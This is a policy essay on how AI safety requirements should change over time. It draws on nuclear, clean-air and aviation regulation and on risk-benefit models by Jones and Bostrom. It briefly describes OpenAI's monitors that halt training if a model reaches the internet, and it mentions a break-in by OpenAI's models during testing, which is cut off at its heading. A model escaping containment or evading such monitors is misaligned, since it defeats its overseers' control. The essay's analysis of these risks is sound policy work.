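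The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal, and was still writing a framework to make these practices official. The proposal answers an earlier complaint in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which praised the 2025 version for covering misaligned models inside the company but objected that it set no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

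In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, staff had up to 30 minutes to decide whether a serious alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The two times measure different things, but an automatic stop is stricter than leaving the decision to staff.

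OpenAI has also moved closer to Anthropic's view that no company can do this alone. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies and for government measures, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. OpenAI promised to publish specific proposals on pacing later.

### Which bars have risen

The three companies' policies meet some meanings of a rising bar much better than others.

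| Meaning | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for more capable models | Partly: firm minimum protections against weapons, mostly goals and recommendations beyond that | Yes, unless a careless rival leads it to loosen them | Yes, but with exceptions for security if public models are less secure |
| A lower limit on residual risk | No | No | No |
| A limit on total harm as use grows | No, though one threshold depends partly on how much people rely on a model | No | No |
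| Stronger evidence of safety | Yes, mainly through Risk Reports | Yes, in practice since August 2026 | Partly: the company must explicitly decide that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models depends on their ability, how heavily people rely on them, and how much access they have to sensitive systems. The same model could therefore cross the threshold after a company gave it more responsibility. The threshold accounts for this danger from growing use, but not for the increase in misuse that comes with more customers.

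The evidence that companies provide has improved most, though they still produce nearly all of it themselves. Anthropic promises a full outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a highly capable model is involved and the public version of the report leaves out important information. METR's review of the August report went beyond that minimum. Anthropic has also given up one kind of evidence. Under its old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a positive case that the risks were acceptable, but that threshold no longer exists.

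None of the three policies commits the company to accepting less risk over time. Anthropic's upleveling commitment could still reduce risk when a rival finds a better safeguard. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra could do the same if it became a rule, because any improvement in one model's behavior would become the minimum for the next. But OpenAI made that decision about one model and could judge the next one differently.

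## What happened in industries where the safety bar moved with technology?

For decades, regulators have adjusted safety requirements for airlines, British employers, and American nuclear and coal plants as technology or traffic changed.

### The mine road

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a British court had to decide whether a mine's owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner should weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This is still the usual test of whether a British employer has reduced risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

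Under the test, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company can't argue that it is too poor to afford a precaution, or assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it. It also can't choose a cheaper option that protects people less, unless the cost of the safer one is grossly disproportionate. New technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable.

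Put as a formula, a company must adopt a safeguard unless

C > F × A

where C is what the safeguard costs, A is the expected harm it would avoid, and F is the disproportion factor. Under the Hand calculus F would be 1. No court has given F a value, and the HSE has no formula for it, but thinks it should grow with the risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), repeats the suggestion of a former HSE head: up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and around 10 for higher ones.

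A factor above 1 lowers the residual risk. In the earlier example, where each $10 million of safeguards halves the risk, a developer following the Hand calculus stops adding safeguards when expected harm falls to $14.4 million. With a factor of 2, it would have to continue until expected harm fell to $7.2 million, and with a factor of 10, to $1.4 million.

### How a cheaper remedy becomes compulsory

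British nuclear inspectors apply the test between two limits. The upper limit on the annual risk of death is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, the upper and lower limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. If a plant exceeds the upper limit and its operator has no quick remedy, the operator needs a clear plan to reduce the risk, or the plant may have to shut. Below the lower limit, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, although the operator's legal duty continues.

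Suppose a reactor lies between the limits, and a new pump would avoid £2 million of expected harm over the plant's remaining life. If the factor at that level of risk is 5, the operator can refuse the pump at £12 million but has to install it once the price falls to £8 million, even though neither the reactor's risk nor the rule has changed. Installing the pump brings the risk closer to the lower limit, so the factor might drop to 3. The operator would then have to make a second improvement that avoids £500,000 of harm only if it cost no more than £1.5 million.

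So the bar rises quickly where the danger is high, then more slowly. But the HSE lets companies relax their precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable. ONR expects operators of older plants to compare them with modern standards, but may excuse an upgrade if the plant has a fixed closing date, typically within ten years, and its risk stays below the upper limit.

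### Did the British bar only go up?

In the nuclear industry, the safety bar often did move with technology, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned. Its best evidence is that the regulator lowered the limits for routine radiation doses in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the danger had barely changed.

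The lower limit for a member of the public is now 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. It is set at the dose that would add a 1 in a million chance of dying of cancer, using the standard estimate that each sievert adds 5 percent. A transatlantic flight gives about 0.08 mSv, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural and medical sources. Defenders of the limit say it only marks where inspectors should stop pressing for lower doses, but the taskforce says operators and inspectors treat it as a target.

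The newest plant can also raise expectations for the next one, since inspectors treat its features as good practice. When Hitachi-GE proposed a reactor design for Britain, some inspectors compared its fuel handling with that of a quite different reactor at Sizewell. One suggested alternative needed a 230-meter ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after much delay and expense. The company also added air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that limit is the public one of 1 mSv, the filters cut a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure.

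These are case studies chosen by a taskforce whose job was to find ways to build faster, and it calls the dose targets only one of several causes of high costs. But ONR itself acknowledges that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. Operators are partly to blame, because they often find it easier to add a precaution than to argue against it. When Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, over earthquake protection for a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

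The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. It cited Lord Mance, who in the knitting factory case had called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. With a factor of 1, the £8 million pump would no longer be compulsory. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) instead promised to define gross disproportion in law, and aimed to do so by the end of the year. In July the regulator, ONR, published a draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which keeps the upper limits but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level", which inspectors should not treat as a target. ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, some risks that might now stop a license application may become acceptable.

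Much of the British system would suit frontier AI. Developers would have to justify leaving out a safeguard, which is sensible because they know the most about their own models. The draft principles also let inspectors focus on the hazard itself when it is high or the risk is uncertain, as AI companies' capability thresholds do. But nobody can convert a model's score on a hacking test into an estimated number of deaths, as a nuclear inspector can with a radiation dose. Good practice is also harder to identify. ONR says good practice is less helpful in novel situations, and Ziosi and colleagues find that rapid change has left frontier AI without a stable scientific consensus.

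### Why American reactors became expensive

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The engineer Jack Devanney argued in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that such a rule prevents nuclear power from ever being cheap. If a reactor could produce electricity for three cents a unit while coal costs five, regulators can conclude that the operator has two cents to spend on more protection, which uses up the saving.

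That would follow from a rule based on what the industry can afford, like the feasible precaution standard that Keating defends, but not from weighing costs against benefits. In 1975 the NRC decided that equipment to reduce a plant's routine releases was worthwhile if it cost no more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided (a rem is a hundredth of a sievert), or $2 million per death by the 5 percent estimate. With that price fixed, a plant might have to add another filter because filters got cheaper, but not because electricity did. In 2022 the NRC raised its general figure to $5,200, about the same after inflation. Devanney could still be right about how regulators behaved, since inspectors could ask for more than the formula required.

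*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs nearly tripled, after inflation, for American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Reactors still unfinished at the time of the accident cost far more, partly because requirements changed during construction. South Korea's costs fell over several decades, although other researchers have questioned those figures. South Korea also follows the international principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, so the principle alone can't explain the American increase.

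*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) examines the increase in more detail. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising labor. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the supervision may also have been a response to regulation, but the findings still make it hard to believe that safety rules used up every saving. The dose principle is only a small part of those rules, and requirements for preventing accidents probably mattered much more.

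### When an existing plant has to change

The NRC also has a backfit rule, which limits the changes it can require at existing plants. The commission normally can't require a change unless an analysis shows that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the gain justifies the cost. Cost doesn't count if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum that every plant must provide. The commission strengthened the rule in the 1980s, after years of complaints about shifting requirements.

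After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC applied both parts of the rule. It ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators in case they lost power, and treated this as part of adequate protection. It also considered requiring filters on the emergency vents of reactors like those at Fukushima, but dropped the proposal in 2015 after an analysis found that the safety gain was too small. An accident can therefore raise the minimum for every plant, but lesser improvements still have to pass a cost test.

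A backfit rule for AI would spare developers from rebuilding their safeguards every time a researcher published a slightly better one. The case for it is weaker than in nuclear power, though, because a company can update a model on its own servers without altering a physical plant. Requiring a "substantial" safety gain could also exclude small updates that matter in combination. If each of ten updates reduced expected harm by 5 percent, none might qualify alone, but together they would reduce it by about 40 percent. The rule would need to consider small updates as a group, with an exception for urgent repairs.

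The American nuclear regulator also stations inspectors at every operating plant, who can check whether an operator has installed the equipment it promised. AI developers mostly inspect themselves, so an AI regulator that had to prove a substantial safety gain would depend on them for much of its evidence.

### A moving duty gives way to fixed limits

The United States is now moving away from its dose principle. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to reconsider the principle and the "linear no-threshold" model on which it rests. The model assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk in proportion to its size. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC was also told to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed ones. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, then removed the principle from its rules.

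On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed to do the same for commercial plants while keeping its dose limits for workers and the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", in which facilities must take more precautions as workers' possible doses approach the limit. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, the proposal would let existing plants keep their current programs and would also relax dose limits for releases into the environment. The public comment period closed on August 31, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the commission planned to issue final rules in November.

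The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" and not lowering the standard for safety. The commission was keeping the workers' dose limits but weakening the duty to reduce doses further below them. Suppose a $500 shield would cut one worker's yearly dose from 10 mSv to 5, both below the American limit of 50. By the standard estimate, each year of work with the shield would lower the worker's risk of fatal cancer by 1 in 4,000. The old principle would require the employer to install such a cheap shield, while fixed limits alone would let the employer leave the worker at 10 mSv indefinitely. A graded approach might still require the shield, depending on where the grades begin.

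Critics say the proposal is inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the commission reaffirmed the no-threshold model while abandoning the principle based on it. If even low doses do harm in proportion to their size, reducing them has some benefit. The commission can reply that the benefit may be too small to justify the paperwork, but that argument is about costs rather than radiation. Nuclear engineer Katy Huff also argues that loosening the rules without new research won't speed up construction, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026).

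Britain tightened its radiation dose targets in 2006 without new estimates of the danger, and the United States is loosening its rules while keeping the same model of radiation risk. Politics can evidently influence a duty that moves with technology. AI regulators also could not simply switch to fixed limits, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to do, because they have no equivalent of a dose limit.

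### Clean new power plants and dirty old ones

The Clean Air Act of 1970 tied pollution limits to technology more directly by requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits for new plants on the best emission-reduction system it found "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In 1971 the agency limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. In 1979 it kept that limit and required most new plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide they would otherwise emit, mainly with devices called scrubbers.

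The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act added a case-by-case test for large new plants in areas with clean air. Each applicant must use the "best available control technology", so a method that works at one plant can become the starting point for the next application. The bar can therefore rise before the Environmental Protection Agency rewrites its national standard. Permit officials still consider costs, and an applicant can explain why a method wouldn't suit its plant.

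Old plants escaped most of these requirements unless their owners modified them in ways that increased pollution. Congress expected the old plants to wear out and close, but the exemption made them more valuable. For example, an old plant might emit 50,000 tons a year and a modern replacement 5,000. If a stricter rule cuts the replacement's emissions to 2,500 tons but makes it so expensive that the owner keeps the old plant for three more years, the delay adds 135,000 tons of pollution. The cleaner replacement would take 54 years to make up for it.

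Exempting older plants from the stricter rules for new ones clearly discouraged owners from changing them, but whether this made the air dirtier overall is less certain. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. It found that the stricter treatment of new plants kept older equipment in use, but found no significant increase in emissions as a result. *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), by List, Millimet and McHone, studied manufacturing plants in New York State. It found that owners avoided modifications that might bring their plants under the rules for new ones, but found little evidence that they delayed closing old plants.

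In 1990 Congress instead limited total sulfur emissions from old and new power plants together. Owners could still run old plants, but they had to hold a permit for every ton emitted, and they could trade permits. The final cap of 8.95 million tons a year was about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980. Emissions fell below it in 2007, three years before the deadline.

An AI regulator could require safeguards that have been adequately demonstrated. Once one developer had shown that a filter worked at a tolerable cost, others would need it, or something as good, before releasing their next model. Exempting existing models would give customers and attackers a reason to keep using them, though probably not for long, since companies replace models far more often than they replace power plants. The exemption would do the most harm where an old model remained useful for misuse, or where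 the developer had published the weights and could no longer update them.

The cap on total pollution would be harder to copy for AI. Instruments in smokestacks measure sulfur dioxide continuously, so officials know how much each plant emits. A regulator that issued permits for the expected harm from AI models would have no such instrument and would be relying on estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

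### Flying more without crashing more

Aviation regulators have tightened some limits because traffic grew. Air route planners use a "target level of safety", the highest acceptable rate of fatal accidents caused by aircraft getting too close to each other. There are separate targets for sideways, lengthways and vertical separation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, recommended a limit of 20 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours for each direction, then lowered it to 5 for en-route systems introduced after 2000.

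Suppose aircraft in one region fly 10 million hours a year. At the old limit, planners would accept one fatal accident in each direction every five years. If traffic grew to 40 million hours and the limit stayed the same, they would accept four every five years. Under the new limit, they would again accept only one. European regulators used similar reasoning in 2001, when they limited accidents caused directly by air traffic management to 1.55 per 100 million flight-hours. They wanted traffic to grow without increasing the number of accidents.

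Not every aviation limit moved. Engineers derived the long-standing limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour, for each type of catastrophic equipment failure, from the accident record. There had been about one serious accident per million hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Engineers divided that share among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures:

(1 in 1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1 in 1,000,000,000

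Flying has become much safer since then. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Barnett and Reig Torra put a passenger's risk of dying at 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. The numerical targets don't explain all of the improvement, because engines, training, weather forecasting and accident investigation also got better. But the figures show that an industry can greatly reduce its risk per use while serving many more people.

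Airlines also used some of the benefit of better technology to increase capacity. In 1997, planners cut the vertical distance between aircraft at high altitudes over the North Atlantic from 2,000 feet to 1,000. More precise altimeters made this possible, but the planners still had to show that the collision risk met the lower target.

Planners could not have shown this by waiting for crashes, because by the rule used earlier for test attacks, supporting a rate of 5 in a billion takes about 600 million flight-hours without an accident. Instead, they measure how often aircraft make smaller, more frequent errors, such as straying from their assigned heights and routes, and use a mathematical model to estimate from these how often two aircraft would collide.

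AI developers could try the same with attempted jailbreaks, blocked attacks and unauthorized actions. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, recommends something similar, citing the petroleum industry, where investigations of accidents and near misses are meant to reveal unknown risks. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but their point about near misses doesn't depend on that forecast. The company frameworks they criticize date from 2023 to early 2025.

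Learning from past incidents works in aviation because aircraft designs fly for decades and their instruments aren't capable of deliberate deception. A frontier model may be out of date within months, so its near misses reveal less about its successor, and attackers change their methods when a filter stops them. Like aircraft manufacturing, frontier AI has few companies, so it is practical to collect all their incidents in one place. But airlines report to investigators who can examine the wreckage and publish what they find, while an AI developer usually decides which incidents to disclose.

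## When should the bar stay where it is or come down?

A safety bar can come down as well as go up. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants to drop its duty to keep cutting radiation doses. A ratchet, a bar that can rise but never fall, would rule that out for AI. Critics of a ratchet argue that larger benefits justify larger risks, that society adapts to new dangers, and that early rules may prove too strict. They also argue that strict rules for one model achieve little once anyone can download a similar one.

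Only the argument from benefits directly implies that society should accept more residual risk. If defenses have improved, or the original rule was based on an overestimate of the danger, a developer can drop some safeguards and stay within the old limit.

### What people accept in return for benefits

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) tried to infer acceptable risk from the risks the public already tolerated. He argued that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction. He estimated that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. He also thought people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

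Trial and error is a poor method for dangers that might leave nobody to correct the mistake. People also don't necessarily accept a risk because they live with it. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies. The members saw little systematic relationship between existing risks and benefits, and generally thought the risks were too high. They would, however, accept more risk from more beneficial activities. This small survey supports Starr's premise about benefits but undermines his method, because it suggests that existing risks are not the ones people would choose.

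### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones applied the argument from benefits to the most extreme AI risk. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services, at a rate g each year. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until

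v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6. If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year at a yearly risk of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. People should then use it until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

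| Value of γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

His rule can also support a rising bar. The highest yearly risk worth taking is g/v(c), which is about 1.7 percent today for growth of 10 percent. If γ is 2, it falls to 1 percent once people are 57 percent richer. Richer people have more to lose and gain less from another increase in income, so prosperity from AI is a reason to tolerate less risk for the same rate of growth.

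Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than higher incomes do. In a second version of the model, society takes a single gamble to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. With γ at 2, it should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even unlimited consumption raises that figure only to 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk for the original gamble rises to 29 percent. A developer relying on this argument would therefore need good evidence that its AI will lengthen lives, which a better coding assistant is unlikely to do.

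Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations.

His 2023 model has no option to wait until AI is safer, which he acknowledges might be the best choice. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. According to a correction in August 2025, an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was best. This is a reason not to rely heavily on any one model's figures.

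### Surgery on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the same gamble for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people longer lives than never launching it when

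(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is not a sensible safety bar, because it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while research makes AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterward (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that society should wait until the risk has fallen to

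(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

or launch at once if it is already lower. If research halves the risk every year, r is about 0.69, and the highest acceptable risk is 3.4 percent. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the figure is 19 percent, and it returns to 97 percent only when research achieves nothing. So this argument for accepting large risks also implies a much stricter bar when safety methods are improving quickly.

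The delays are fairly short. Starting from a 20 percent risk, society would wait about two and a half years if the risk halved annually, and about eight months if it fell by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause to study the real system before full deployment. He would let test results decide how long the pause lasts. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development toward less careful countries or become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

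One objection to the surgery comparison is that a patient chooses the operation and bears most of the risk, while a company that launches a dangerous AI imposes the risk on everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. In Jones's model, poorer people should also be more willing to gamble. But neither point means that those people have agreed to the risk or would receive the benefits. By Starr's estimate, people would accept only about a thousandth as much risk from a launch imposed on them as from one they had chosen.

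The models also treat extinction as a large number of individual deaths. Jones points out that his model does not distinguish between a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the first is worse, with good reason, because after a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors can compensate victims' families, change the rules and have children.

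In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. In an online discussion of the paper, he agreed that his calculation leaves out some of their preferences, such as wanting the world not to end. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, Häggström has more to gain from an early launch than most younger critics.

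Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and AI that would make unlimited consumption possible, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If the AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad should probably reject that way of adding up lives.

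Most decisions about the safety bar have much lower stakes than a choice between superintelligence and ordinary life. If a safeguard delays a release by two months or blocks some useful work, the developer can count only those two months of use or that work as lost, not every cure that AI might one day find.

### Two months with Claude Mythos Preview

A capability can become less dangerous when potential victims prepare for it. Suppose a developer must keep expected harm from hacking to $10 million a year. Its model attracts 1,000 serious hacking attempts a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. Without a filter, one attempt in 100 succeeds, so the expected harm is $100 million. A filter that stops nine-tenths of the successes brings this down to the limit. If software makers then repair enough flaws that only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without the filter, the developer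 could remove the filter and still meet the limit.

Anthropic gave defenders time to prepare in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software, and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

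On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Automated filters look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and quotes Anthropic as saying the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

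Anthropic attributed the release to better safeguards rather than safer software, so these two months don't prove that society adapted and the bar could come down. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic let more people use the model but still restricted what most of them could do with it. In April, it had said that defending the world's software "might take years". After a flaw is found, somebody has to repair it and users have to install the repair.

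People also disagree about how much danger there was to adapt to. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws in software from exploiting them. Epoch combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would force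 software makers to repair flaws much faster.

Other assessments varied. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, called on governments to treat the model as an urgent national security risk.

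Restricting the model was still reasonable, because Anthropic had to decide before outsiders could settle these questions. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, as Epoch AI estimated, ordinary progress would have produced similar hacking ability by about November 2026, so the restriction would have given defenders only months to prepare.

Faster attacks can also undo some of the defenders' work. In October, Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that a model with public weights could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Defenders will probably adapt even more slowly to biological weapons, because a government can't update people's immune systems the way a company updates software.

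### When early rules prove too strict

People who write safety rules for a new technology have little experience to go on. Biologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began combining DNA from different organisms. Leading researchers called for a halt to some experiments in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines two years later. The agency began relaxing them in 1978, after research made the worst outcomes look less likely. A rule that allowed restrictions only to tighten would have kept the original ones in place however harmless the experiments turned out to be.

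Anthropic likewise decided that its first threshold for self-copying models was too low. But people who judge their own company's threshold may also want to release the product it is delaying.

A period without incidents is weak evidence that a rule was unnecessary. A model with a 1 in 20 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year has a 95 percent chance of not causing one in its first year. And if the model had strong safeguards throughout, they may be why no incidents occurred.

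Good test results can be almost as uninformative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk therefore passes each test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. Someone who starts out thinking a system is equally likely to have either level of risk, and then sees it pass five tests in a row, should still think there is a 36 percent chance that it has the higher one.

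### The lead over public models is about three months

A filter on a company's own servers prevents less harm once attackers can download a similar model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day each day until someone publishes the weights of a better model. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when its weights came out in November.

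Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public tests may overstate how capable open models are. Companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

Suppose a filter prevents $9 million of harm a month and costs $3 million a month, including the value of the useful work it blocks. In the three months before an equally dangerous public model appears, it prevents $27 million of harm at a cost of $9 million. After that, 80 percent of the attackers it would have stopped use the public model instead, with the same success. The filter then prevents only $1.8 million of harm a month, less than the $3 million it costs.

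This is a good argument for eventually relaxing that filter, but not for setting a low bar for the most capable models. By the time the public model arrives, the developer probably has a more capable model that nobody can download, and the same reasoning supports strict safeguards for it. So the requirements for a particular capability could come down as it spreads, while those for the newest model keep going up.

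The public model also has to be equally dangerous in the same area. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the general score of a recent closed model, but Moonshot deliberately weakened its hacking skills, so it would be a mistake to remove another company's hacking safeguards because of that score. If a lead lasts only about three months, developers have a strong reason to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did.

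### What it should take to lower the bar

The evidence should match the reason for the change.

| Reason for lowering the bar | What the developer should show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Larger benefits | The value of what the safeguard blocks or delays, who would gain and who would bear the risk | Hopes for what AI in general will do |
| Better defenses | Simulated attacks on both updated and neglected systems, and how many users have installed the repairs | A count of flaws found |
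| An overestimated danger | Tests with safeguards off, in which experts try hard to get dangerous results | A year without an accident |
| Similar public models | Tests of a public model in the same dangerous area, and an estimate of how many attackers would switch to it | Similar scores on a general index |

The developer should have to produce this evidence, especially since it profits from looser rules. British employers must do the same when they leave out a precaution. Independent testers should check the developer's work and have enough access to repeat the important parts. To show that defenses have improved, the developer would also need information from software makers and governments, since it can't tell from its own records how many hospitals have updated their computers.

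Making the developer prove its case has a drawback, as Bostrom's argument about delay implies. If nobody has to respond to the developer's evidence, a temporary restriction can last for years after it is no longer needed. A review date would help, as long as the restriction did not lapse automatically when the evidence was still poor.

The amount of proof required should also depend on whether the developer can reverse the change. A company that relaxes a filter on its own servers can start with a few hundred vetted customers, watch for misuse and restore the filter within hours. Before a company publishes a model's weights, which it cannot recall, it should have to show that the model is safe enough even if users remove its safeguards.

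## Should fixed triggers, regulators or courts move the bar?

Somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to raise or lower the bar. Legislators can write a trigger into law in advance, or they can leave the decision to a regulator, or to the courts after an accident. A break-in by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 is a useful test of these methods because it happened during the company's own testing, where most safety rules are weakest.

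### The breach at Hugging Face

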